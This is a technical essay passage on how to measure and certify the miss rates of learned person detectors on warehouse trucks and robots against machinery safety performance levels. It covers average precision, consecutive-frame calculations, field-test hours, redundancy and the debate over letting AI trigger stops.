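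Near misses would reveal more failures than injuries do, but employers do not have to include them in OSHA's severe injury reports. If a truck fails to detect a worker who jumps aside, the failure does not appear in the federal data. The haul truck incident in Western Australia is useful partly because the regulator published it even though nobody was hurt.

None of these records identifies a learned detector as part of the stopping system, and none gives grounds for tracing an injury to one. This is very little evidence about whether learned detectors are safe, because nearly all the dated cases come from 2021 or earlier and the narratives rarely describe the sensors, let alone the software. RecallCheck's *Coca-Cola Refreshments* records only that an AGV struck an employee in Louisiana in 2015 and fractured the person's left leg, a description that would also fit an accident in which a neural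 network failed to recognize a crouching worker.

Suresh and colleagues suggest including the robot's model number in injury reports. That would help investigators find out which sensors the vehicle had when it left the factory, but not what those sensors registered. To identify which part of the detection and stopping process failed, they would also need the vehicle's speed, the protective field in use, any muting, and the times at which the detector responded and the brakes engaged. For a learned detector, they would also need the original images or point clouds, because a log of detections alone has no entry for a person the detector missed.

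## How rarely a person may be missed, and how to measure it

ISO 3691-4 requires PL d for detecting people, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. At that limit, a truck running day and night would fail dangerously about once in 114 years. Developers of learned detectors usually report instead a score for how well the network marked the objects in a set of test images. To convert this score into an hourly failure rate, an engineer has to know which people the network misses, for how many images in a row, and how often the truck meets anyone.

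### Why average precision hides dangerous misses

Testers usually score a detector by its average precision. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold raises its recall (the share of objects it finds) but usually reduces its precision (the share of its reports that are correct). Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all object classes.

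*Synthetica* (2024), a paper on training robot vision with artificial images, points out that average precision comes from information retrieval, where a wrong result means only a little extra scrolling for the user. It argues that false detections matter far more for a robot that acts on what it detects. For a truck that brakes for people, a miss is the more dangerous error. Average precision does not distinguish between these cases because it does not account for what each error would cause.

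Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people and two detectors each miss 50 of them. One misses people 30 m away, and the other misses everyone crouching within 3 m. Their average precision could be identical. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this score over all classes, so if a detector has ten classes and its score for people falls from 95% to 85% while the others stay the same, its mAP falls by only one point. Average precision also summarizes performance at every confidence threshold, whereas a truck operates at only one.

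*USC* (2022) notes that mAP also depends on a preset threshold for how much a reported box must overlap the true one. At the common threshold of 0.5, a box that covers only the top 55% of a person counts as correct. If the software estimates distance from the bottom edge of that box, and the camera is 1 m above the floor, a 1.8 m tall worker who is 3 m away would appear to be nearly 16 m away, and the truck would keep driving.

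The 2024 survey *Safe object detection in AMRs* concludes that mAP is unsuitable for evaluating safety functions because nothing links it to dangerous failures. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that a network with a high mAP can still make systematic errors.

*EPSM* (2025) demonstrates the problem with a scenario in which a car approaches a junction and its detector misses one vehicle, which is coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other objects. A safety score that accounts for the shrinking distance falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames. The two kinds of score agree in most scenarios, according to the paper, but exceptions like this one can cause accidents.

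### Metrics that count the dangerous misses

One remedy is to weight each object by the danger it represents. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes a safety-weighted recall, which is roughly the total weight of the objects found divided by the total weight of the objects present. Suppose five people are in view, one of them 1 m ahead with a weight of 1 and four in a distant aisle with a weight of 0.1 each. A detector that misses only the nearest person has an ordinary recall of 80% but a safety-weighted recall of 29%.

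In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) count only the misses that could contribute to a particular accident. To assess the risk of driving into a stopped car, for example, they test the detector on images with a car directly ahead and ignore its errors on everything else. Engineers can then trace the result to a specific hazard, which they can't do with mean average precision (mAP).

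The timing of misses also matters. If a detector misses every fourth frame at 25 frames a second, it misses a person for 40 ms at a time. If the same share of misses in a ten-second recording falls in one stretch, the gap lasts 2.5 s, and a truck moving at 2.0 m/s travels 5 m without detecting the person. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that, in simulated driving, raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%, while the length of the gaps had a much larger influence.

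*GateTrace* (2026) therefore counts missed passages of people instead of missed frames. Among passages that two human reviewers confirmed, the tracking software ByteTrack missed 8 of 18 in which the person was hard to see and none of 18 in which the person was clearly visible. Frame scores were still useful for choosing between trackers, since they clearly contradicted the passage counts in only 3 of 56 comparisons. But they do not measure how many people the better tracker never reports.

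### Nine frames in a row

Kurzidem and colleagues tried to connect their person detector's miss rate directly to a performance level. They were aiming for PL b, whose upper limit is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. On their deliberately difficult test set, the network's miss rate was 0.2518 per frame. They proposed combining consecutive frames, so that the system fails only if the network misses the person in all of them. Nine frames is the smallest number that gives a value below 10⁻⁵: 0.2518⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, while eight frames would give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

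Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. The researchers state that the method requires statistically independent samples, which they equate with having no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies. Their detector had such insufficiencies, so it has not met PL b, and the calculation shows only what combining frames could achieve under ideal conditions.

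The table shows three ways in which a network could miss about a quarter of all people per frame.

| Whom the network misses | Chance of missing a given person in nine consecutive frames |
|---|---|
| Everyone, in a random quarter of frames | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One person in 1,000 in every frame, everyone else in a random quarter of frames | 10⁻³ |
| One person in four in every frame, everyone else never | 0.25 |

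The total number of misses does not distinguish between these cases. In the middle row, one unrecognizable person in 1,000 makes the result about 250 times worse, and combining 90 frames instead of nine would barely improve it. To find out which row is closest to the truth, a tester has to follow individual people through whole encounters and record how long each run of misses lasts.

The first row is the least realistic. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) observes that detections close together in time are highly correlated, although standard tracking methods assume they are not. Salay and colleagues explain that whether errors are independent depends on their cause. Raindrops disturb each lidar scan differently, so errors from rain may be independent. If a car's paint reflects too little light, the same error recurs in every scan. On a truck, errors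 from flickering image noise may likewise be independent, but errors caused by a person's hooded jacket or crouching posture recur from frame to frame.

Combining frames has drawbacks even when the misses are independent. Nine frames at 25 frames a second take 0.36 seconds, in which a truck moving at 2.0 m/s travels 0.72 m, and the designer must add this to the stopping distance. Stopping whenever any of the nine frames contains a detection also increases false stops. If the network falsely detects a person in 1% of frames at random, nearly 9% of nine-frame sequences will contain at least one false detection.

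### From encounters to hours

The nine-frame calculation also compares two different units. Nine frames cover one encounter with a person, so 4 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability per encounter, while the limit for PL b is a rate per hour. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that safety standards use a probability of failure per demand for functions needed at most once a year, and an hourly frequency for those needed more often. It adds that the two measures are not directly convertible. For misses caused by a functional insufficiency, the connection is the number of encounters:

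dangerous misses per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a miss per encounter

At ten encounters an hour, a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter becomes 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is four times the limit for PL b and falls in the band for PL a. The hourly rate stays below the PL b limit only at fewer than about 2.5 encounters an hour.

If the frames were independent, this mistake would be easy to correct, because combining 11 frames would reduce the rate to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. But combining frames doesn't correct a persistent miss, however many are used. At ten encounters an hour, the network can be allowed to persistently miss no more than one person in a million.

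Most misses may injure nobody, because the person must also be in the machine's way. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the automotive standard ISO 21448 allows for this. The standard calculates the acceptable error rate by dividing the acceptable rate of harm by the probability that an error occurs in dangerous circumstances, that nobody can avert the consequences, and that they are severe. If one error in ten causes harm, the acceptable error rate is ten times the acceptable rate of harm. This adjustment is harder to justify under ISO 13849-1, because the risk assessment that leads to PL b or PL d already considers how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid the danger. Adjusting the acceptable miss rate as well could count those factors twice.

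Salay and colleagues' case study shows how misleading a figure can be without its unit. In the study, a car approaches a stopped vehicle using a lidar detector, PointPillars, that processes ten frames a second. The software stops tracking the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and after about five more frames without braking, a collision is unavoidable. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

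| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate, with a 99% confidence interval | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses in one approach | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Weighting the two kinds of scene by how common they are gives a probability of about 10⁻⁴ per approach. The researchers then multiply this by 0.0022, the share of frames in which an approach to a junction ends, which gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. This is a probability per frame, although the same number would fit PL d if it were an hourly rate. At ten frames a second, this is about 8 × 10⁻³ per hour, or one potential crash every five days of continuous driving.

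That bound is high mainly because the researchers had little data. If they had used the measured miss rate of 4.5% for crowded scenes, the last figure in the table would have been about 10⁻⁷ instead of 2 × 10⁻³. Raising a miss rate to the ninth or fourteenth power greatly magnifies any uncertainty in it. In the case study, they also assumed that misses are independent, which they consider appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones.

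### From a system limit to a limit per image

Engineers can run the same calculation in reverse, starting with the limit for the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. Because the pilot is also watching for signs, the loss of a warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance permits 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which divides the permitted total among the components, allots the sign detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves that limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

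The detector has time to examine 12 images before the aircraft must brake. Software confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them, so the warning fails if the detector misses it in seven or more. If misses are independent and every image has the same miss probability p, the probability of failure is the sum of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ from k = 7 to k = 12, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. This sum is 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is 0.124. Pai requires a p of 0.1, which lowers the sum to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

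The second column of figures below applies the same steps to an imaginary truck.

| Step | Taxiing aircraft | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for missed detections | 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight | 10⁻⁶ per hour (PL d) |
| Encounters | 2 signs per flight | 10 people per hour |
| Limit per encounter | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Images per encounter | 12 | 9 |
| Detections needed | 6 | 1 |
| Highest miss rate per image, if misses are independent | 0.124 | 0.167 |

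The truck's limit seems generous, since the detector could miss one person in six in each image. If the truck needed two detections before braking, to reduce false stops, the limit would be about one in ten. A good detector might achieve either figure on ordinary images of people.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images of a runway are not independent, and argues that engineers may use the binomial formula to set a requirement but not to verify that a detector meets it. For example, a detector that always misses one sign in ten and never misses the others satisfies the limit of 0.1 per image, but its failure rate of one sign in ten is 500 times the limit per taxi operation. Pai's requirements also include the limit per taxi operation, so a tester who checked all of them would find the problem.

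However, checking the limit per taxi operation directly, with 95% confidence, takes about 15,000 operations without a failure. For the limit per image, Pai calculates that estimating the miss rate to within 0.012 takes at least 26,393 samples. These must be independent, so 12 images of the same sign do not count as 12 samples.

### A system with an hourly figure

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), Thumm, Frei and colleagues calculated an hourly failure rate for a camera-based safety system and measured the correlation between samples instead of assuming there was none. Their robot is a fixed arm working near one person. A neural network locates 13 of the person's joints in images from two cameras. A second network uses the last 50 poses (two seconds) to predict the next ten (0.4 seconds).

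The software surrounds each predicted joint with a sphere that should contain the joint's true position, and it fills in the body between the spheres. The arm makes a movement only if it could stop completely without entering the region the body might occupy. Otherwise it continues with the last movement that passed this check, which ends in a stop.

The researchers set the size of the spheres by conformal prediction, a method that derives a safety margin from a model's past errors. They ran the network on recordings not used in its training and divided each error by the network's predicted uncertainty. For each joint and each future moment, they chose a factor at least as large as 99.99% of these ratios. In operation, the radius of a sphere is this factor times the predicted uncertainty, so a factor of 6 and an uncertainty of 2 cm would give a radius of 12 cm. The 99.99% coverage is guaranteed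 only for movements of the same kind as those in the recordings. In the test, 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ of the joint positions were outside their spheres, more than the intended 10⁻⁴.

A joint outside its sphere is harmless unless the arm is about to move there, so the researchers calculated the hourly rate as N × P(F) × P(D | F). N is the number of safety checks per hour, which is 900,000 at one every 4 ms. P(F) is the probability that at least one joint is outside its sphere. P(D | F) is the probability that, when this happens, the arm touches the person during a movement the software had approved.

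To estimate P(F), the researchers tested the prediction on overlapping two-second windows of recorded motion. Neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 poses, so one awkward movement can cause a run of failures. The researchers measured how long these runs last and reduced the sample size to match. They then halved it because the data contained each recording in two nearly identical versions. If failures stayed correlated over 25 windows, for example, 100,000 windows would count as 4,000 independent samples, or 2,000 after the halving.

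To estimate P(D | F), they placed the 436 windows in which the prediction had failed at random positions and angles around a simulated arm. The 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements produced four critical failures. They then combined the upper confidence limits for both probabilities and obtained a rate of at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with 99.999% confidence.

| How the software sizes the region around the person | Median volume | Critical failures | Upper bound per hour |
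|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes any body part may move at 2.0 m/s, as in ISO 13855 | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal prediction | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal prediction with one strict factor for all joints and moments | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The network's own uncertainty, without conformal prediction | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

Conformal prediction gave the arm much more room to work than the conventional assumption did, but its failure rate was higher. The last row shows the danger of relying on a network's own estimate of its uncertainty, which allowed about 17,000 times as many dangerous failures per hour.

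### Why the figure does not amount to PL d

The bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ is just below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶, but Thumm and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for PL d. A performance level also depends on the circuit's design and on measures against systematic and software faults. The researchers' system has a single channel with no redundant hardware, so on its own it cannot meet Category 3, a fault-tolerant architecture.

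The figure also excludes component faults, which an assessor estimates from data such as how many switching cycles a contactor survives, as Ding and colleagues describe. That leaves only 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the cameras, computer, controller and brakes together, less than the 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ that MiR gives for just the overspeed cut-out on the MiR600.

The test conditions limit the result further. The recordings come from Human3.6M, a public motion-capture dataset, and all the test motion came from one participant. The simulation replayed each failed prediction about 600 million times, so it gives a very precise estimate of how often those 436 failures would matter, but it does not cover failures that other people's movements would cause. The test also excluded movements faster than 2.0 m/s.

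The simulated person was in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. If a real worker spent ten times as long there and the risk rose in proportion, the bound would be close to 10⁻⁵, the upper limit of PL b. In trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it, but the paper does not report how many trials there were. The median processing time was 66 ms on a powerful desktop computer, longer than the 40 ms between images. The researchers list real-time guarantees as future work.

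The failure rate would not apply to a truck, mainly because the system assumes that exactly one person is always present. It has to predict where that person will move, whereas a truck's system must first detect that somebody is there. The method of correcting for correlated samples would still apply.

### Three million hours without a failure

A manufacturer could avoid these modelling assumptions by running a fleet and counting the failures. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). When a test of T hours has no failures, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which that result would have a 5% probability. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05) / T, or about 3 / T. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set the test distance for automatic emergency braking in cars.

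| Upper limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots running 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (PL b) | 300,000 | 15 days |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ (PL c) | 1 million | 50 days |
| 10⁻⁶ (PL d) | 3 million | 150 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (PL e) | 30 million | 1,500 days |

A manufacturer with 100 robots would need more than four years to show that they meet PL d's limit. Raising the confidence to 99% would take 4.6 million hours, and the 99.999% that Thumm and colleagues used would take 11.5 million.

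The detector also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate were exactly 10⁻⁶ per hour, it would complete 3 million hours without a failure only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, nearly 30 times below the limit.

A single failure ends the test. A plan that allowed for one failure from the start would need 4.7 million hours. The manufacturer must not switch to that plan after a failure, because each extension gives an inadequate detector another chance to pass by luck. Betschinske and colleagues describe sequential tests that let engineers check the results as they accumulate. With these tests, engineers don't have to restart after every failure, but the minimum test length is rarely shorter.

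The test also needs another record of who was present, such as data from a certified scanner or a staff review of the recordings, because a detector does not record the people it misses. The scanner can keep control of the brakes during the test, so a miss by the learned detector need not endanger anyone. But the count would omit anyone missed by both the scanner and the detector, unless somebody found them in the recordings.

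### After an update or at a new site

The formula assumes a constant failure rate. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) point out that the rate may change after a system update or a move to a new environment. Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so a version that has learned to recognize crouching workers may be worse at recognizing people who carry boxes. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero with each new version. If a manufacturer with 1,000 robots released a new version every 90 days, each version would accumulate 1.8 million hours, too few to show that it meets the PL d limit even with no failures.

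Replaying recorded sensor data through the new software can preserve much of the evidence, and Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice in the car industry. A validated replay can replace a new road test if only the software has changed. A change to the sensors or their mounting still requires a new test, because resolution, position and vibration all affect what the detector receives. The manufacturer also needs to have stored the raw images or point clouds. If developers use the recorded misses to train the next version, good results on the same recordings no longer show how that version would perform on new ones.

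The bound calculated from the 3 million hours is an average over the places where the fleet worked, so it may not hold at a new site. If 10 of the 1,000 robots worked in cold stores, where people wear thick hooded coats, only 30,000 of the hours came from there. Even with no failures, the upper bound for cold stores alone would be 10⁻⁴ per hour, a hundred times the PL d limit. For a type of site the fleet has never visited, the record provides no direct statistical bound.

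### What can replace hours of operation

Evidence from development can shorten the test if an assessor is willing to quantify it. Zhao and colleagues propose a cautious form of Bayesian inference, which updates an initial belief as operating data arrive. The assessor specifies only part of the initial belief, and the method makes the least favourable assumption about the rest.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any field test, that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. The least favourable assumption is a 90% probability that the rate is exactly 10⁻⁷ and a 10% probability that it is just above 10⁻⁶. About 830,000 failure-free hours would then raise the confidence that the detector meets the PL d limit to 95%. With only 50% initial confidence, it would take 3.3 million hours, so the earlier evidence would not shorten the test.

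The saving depends on whether the 90% is justified. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for converting experience with earlier systems into such a number, and they warn that small changes to a system can substantially alter its behaviour. Until one exists, they recommend starting with no preference for any failure rate.

Another approach is to measure the frequency of encounters and the chance of a miss separately. Engineers can record how often trucks meet people in ordinary operation, then estimate the chance of a miss in staged tests, which can produce encounters much faster. At ten encounters an hour, the PL d limit corresponds to 30 million encounters without a miss. A test site that produced 600 an hour would need 50,000 hours instead of 3 million, provided its mix of people, postures and lighting matched real operation. For 95% confidence in the combined result, engineers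 can estimate each quantity with 97.5% confidence.

Staged tests are more efficient for a known weakness. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a crouching person, and the designer allocates half the PL d limit, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, to failures to detect crouching people. At ten encounters an hour, a truck meets a crouching person every 100 hours, so the detector may miss at most one in 20,000. Demonstrating this takes 60,000 varied encounters without a miss, which is expensive but feasible. Repeating one scene 60,000 times would not count, and the test covers only weaknesses somebody has thought of.

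Simulation can produce rare scenes cheaply, and engineers can multiply the failure rate in each by how often the scene occurs. Betschinske and colleagues caution that models of sensors and surroundings are not yet accurate enough for all testing to be virtual, and that small errors in a model can change the outcome considerably. They also doubt that any list of scenarios can include every real-world influence. None of the ten ways to reduce testing that they assessed could fully replace field operation.

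One of the more promising methods uses near-failures, which are much more common than failures. Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the worst events in the data and extrapolates to worse ones. In studies of driving data that Betschinske and colleagues review, it estimated collision rates from far less driving than counting failures would require, although the results depended heavily on the measure of danger used. On a truck, engineers could record how many frames the detector takes to find each person and extrapolate from encounters that took four or five frames to those that would take more than nine. Because the curve would be fitted to people whom the detector finds slowly, it could badly underestimate the number whom the detector never finds, since their encounters need not resemble the slow ones.

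## Whether a learned detector may decide the stop

How reliable a learned detector must be depends on how much control it has over braking, because a miss that is harmless in one arrangement can injure someone in another. The detector can be limited to adding stops to those triggered by a certified scanner, it can be allowed to cancel or shorten the scanner's stops, or it can be the only trigger for stopping.

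### Adding, cancelling and triggering stops

Suppose a truck has a safety laser scanner and a camera with a learned person detector, and a worker is standing in its path.

| What the detector may do | If it misses the worker | If it reports a person who is not there | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add stops | The scanner still stops the truck | The truck makes an extra stop | The detector cannot block the scanner's stop |
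| Cancel stops | The truck may drive on despite the scanner's detection | The truck stops only if the scanner detects something | Wrong cancellations stay within the limit |
| Trigger every stop | The truck does not stop | The truck makes an extra stop | Misses and hardware faults together stay within the limit |

A detector that can only add stops needs the least evidence. Engineers connect it so that the scanner and the detector can each interrupt the drive signal and neither can override the other. The detector helps where the scanner has gaps, such as when somebody leans out above the scanning plane. If it misses that person, they are no worse off than if the truck had no camera. This holds only while nobody relies on the extra stops. If a site raises its speed limit because the trucks now have cameras, the detector becomes part of the protection and its miss rate matters.

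When the detector can cancel stops, the protection no longer depends only on the scanner's failure rate. If a truck meets ten people an hour and the detector wrongly cancels one stop in 1,000, it makes one wrong cancellation every 100 hours on average. At that encounter rate, the PL d limit allows only one wrong cancellation in ten million encounters, the same as for misses when the detector alone triggers the stop. Huemer and colleagues propose smaller margins for fixed objects, which is a milder form of cancelling.

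Whether a missed detection is dangerous depends on what the truck treats as permission to continue. If the truck continues unless the network reports a person, then every time the network misses a person, it cancels a stop. If the truck continues only when the network identifies a harmless object, it still stops for a worker the network fails to recognize, and the only dangerous error is labelling the worker as a harmless object. This stricter rule removes fewer needless stops, because the truck also stops for a box the network doesn't recognize.

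Forklifts loading trailers often crawl or stop because their onboard sensors mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles. In a design by the chip and software company NVIDIA, cameras on the building monitor the loading area, and a controller mutes the forklift's onboard safety system while the forklift is inside the trailer and the software detects no workers nearby. The controller restores the safety system when a worker enters or the camera images become unreliable. It runs on an isolated safety processor but relies on learned detectors to determine whether anyone is present. If they miss a worker entering the area, the safety system stays muted.

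A detector is easier to prove safe if it can decide the stop in only one place. If someone enters the loading area during muting once in 100 hours, the cameras can miss one entry in 10,000 under the PL d limit. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 varied entries without a miss, compared with 30 million encounters for a truck that meets ten people an hour.

### The case for keeping AI out

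In July 2026, Michael Bearman argued in EHS Today that AI should never be responsible for safety decisions in a warehouse. He is chief legal and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, which supplies autonomous mobile robots, according to his EHS Today profile, *Michael Bearman*. He would let AI choose routes and learn from repeated trips, but not decide whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker.

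His premise is that nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation. Warehouses have blind corners, misplaced ladders, changing light and workers wearing headphones. He compares the risk to a chatbot inventing a citation, except that here the system making the error controls a 3,000-pound vehicle.

But no safety function has to work in every situation, and certified scanners also leave people unprotected in some. A site can work out a scanner's gaps in advance and, for example, put a barrier round an overhanging beam, whereas developers discover a network's gaps one at a time. Incomplete knowledge of those gaps does not disqualify a network, but somebody has to show that all of them together, including those nobody has found, cause few enough misses. Bearman's premise is convincing as a claim about how hard that evidence is to get.

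His next premise is that a safety system must follow "defined, verifiable logic rather than probabilistic judgment". Verifying a scanner's logic shows that the truck stops whenever something is in the protective field, but not that a person in danger will always be in that field. In the fatal accident at the Washington bottling plant, the worker was probably under the raised forks, outside the field.

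A system with a learned detector can still have a verifiable final step. In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif describe a robot arm that hands parcels to a worker. Neural networks locate the worker's joints, and the software then divides the space into 5 cm cubes and stops the arm if any cube contains both the robot and the safety margin around the worker. This comparison takes 1 to 3 ms on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and an engineer can check it line by line. But it relies on the joint positions it receives, which are much harder to verify than a laser distance.

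Bearman concludes that the safety layer must be separate from the AI, so that the stop works even when the navigation software misreads the scene. Separation is sound engineering, but it does not rule out AI, because a truck could have a learned person detector that is independent of navigation, with its own cameras, computer and power supply. Only the premises about unknown behaviour and verifiable logic count against such a detector, and they do not apply if it can only add stops, because the certified layer keeps working whatever the detector reports.

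Keeping AI out of the stopping decision can also make a site less safe if needless stops lead the site to mute the scanner, as with forklifts in trailers. A needless stop also preceded the death at the bottling plant. Figures on how often sites mute or shrink protective fields to avoid needless stops are hard to find, so it is unclear how much weight this concern deserves.

### The case for putting it in

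NVIDIA, which sells hardware that runs AI-based safety systems, takes the opposite view, that "AI-driven safety is the key". It argues that traditional safety systems assume structured spaces, but robots are moving out of their cages. On its *Robot Safety* page, NVIDIA promises fewer false stops and higher throughput but gives no figures.

Kurzidem and colleagues argue that conventional measures often restrict machines too much. *PROTECT*, an article on a person-detection project at their institute, Fraunhofer IKS, describes a robot arm that ignores AGVs, slows when a person enters an outer zone and stops only when the person comes closer. Bermuth and colleagues want the system to distinguish between body parts, because a worker's hands may need to be near the robot while the head should always stay at a safe distance.

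Some vehicles cannot stop for every object. *Safe object detection in AMRs* points out that outdoor robots have to drive over kerbs and snow, so they must distinguish people from things they may cross. The survey concludes that this classification has to perform about as well as conventional functional safety. The need to classify objects is a reason to develop learned detectors, but the required performance is a demanding standard for them.

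Agility Robotics currently keeps its two-legged Digit robots behind barriers. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the next generation will run human detection on board as a safety function and share space with people at a distance. The company says developers should measure how often the AI fails and why, and keep monitoring it in use for conditions they did not anticipate. The article gives no miss rate for the new detector.

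Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction* adds the practical argument that people forget, lose or choose not to wear electronic tags, the older way of identifying people. The article also concedes that traditional testing makes it "virtually impossible" to prove a complex AI system safe, and turns to simulation instead. Bearman would agree about testing, but the disagreement is over whether simulation, monitoring and redundancy can make up for its limits.

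The tests supporting the contrary case are still small. Bermuth and colleagues recorded ten people sorting returned parcels and labelled 1,100 images. Their combination of three networks located every joint in every image, and they conclude that AI-based human detection for safety is "not impossible". Even if the images were independent, this result would show only that the miss rate is below about 0.3% per image. The evidence is weaker than that because many images came from the same few seconds of recording. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown long-term reliability.

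### Two channels and the misses they share

If one network misses too many people, developers can add a second channel and have the truck stop whenever either channel detects a person. A miss is then dangerous only when both channels miss the same person. If their misses are independent, two channels that each miss one encounter in 1,000 would together miss one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses are common-cause failures, in which something such as thick dust defeats both channels. These alone occur in one encounter in 10,000. The other misses coincide less than once in a million encounters, so they barely affect the total. The second channel therefore cuts misses by a factor of ten instead of 1,000, and a third with the same weakness would barely reduce them further.

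The same thing can happen without any single cause that always makes both channels fail. For example, 1% of encounters might be difficult, perhaps because the worker is crouching in dim light. If each channel misses 10% of the difficult encounters and none of the others, it again misses one in 1,000 overall. Even if the channels' errors are independent within the difficult encounters, both miss 10% of 10% of 1%, or one in 10,000. For such calculations, Betschinske and colleagues describe a binomial model, which assumes that sensor errors are independent, and a beta-binomial model, which allows for dependence by letting the error probability vary.

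Redundancy can greatly reduce testing if the channels are independent. Showing with 95% confidence that one channel misses fewer than one encounter in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, whereas showing directly that a pair of channels misses fewer than one in a million takes 3 million. Engineers can rely on the shorter tests only if they can justify multiplying the two channels' miss rates, and Betschinske and colleagues identify overlooked dependencies as the main threat to this approach.

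Two sensors do not necessarily provide two channels. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026) works through the example of an AMR in a logistics centre whose all-round lidar and forward-facing depth camera feed the same neural network. If that network has not learned to recognize a crouching worker, good data from both sensors may not help.

### Six detectors on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated what redundancy could achieve for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They took 10⁻⁷ undetected obstacles per hour as the tolerable limit.

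The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera. One channel analyses its images with a neural network, the other with conventional image-processing software. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and uses the shorter distance if their estimates differ. If the channels disagree for long, it also reports a fault. Three of these modules, with different training and software, feed a voter that lets the train continue only if all three report a clear track.

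The researchers assume that each of the six detectors misses 4% of obstacles and that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade the images, twice a day. The last row of the table adds a shared weakness that is not in their calculation.

| Design | Chance of missing an obstacle | Undetected obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module with two detectors | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
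| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Three modules, if one obstacle in 1,000 defeats all six detectors | 10⁻³ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Six mediocre detectors stay below the limit by a factor of nearly 300 if their misses are independent, but exceed it by a factor of more than 800 if one obstacle in 1,000 is undetectable to all of them. Such an obstacle is easy to imagine because all six detectors use cameras, which could miss a grey object on grey ballast.

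To keep the two channels in a module independent, Gleirscher and colleagues give them separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. Fog, snow and sandstorms can still affect both, but the researchers expect at least one channel to detect that its images contain no shapes or only noise, which would trigger an emergency stop. That should work in dense fog, but a thin haze could hide a dark object from both channels while leaving most other shapes visible.

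They also propose a statistical test for the two kinds of image software. For each test image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's result, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are independent. If they are not, the developers retrain the network. But two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so some dependence is a sign that they work. Two detectors that rely on different pixels can also miss the same object. Counting how often both miss the same obstacle would measure shared failures more directly, but would need far more data.

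*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) checks a train's learned signal detector against a map. If the detector finds no signal where the map shows one, the train stops. In simulations, a separate program that had to confirm each detection rejected more correct detections than expected, and the train could still run past a signal the detector missed in cases the map check did not cover. For trucks, a map check could help with fixed objects such as racks, but not with workers, because a map cannot show where they will be.

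### An orchard vehicle with different kinds of channel

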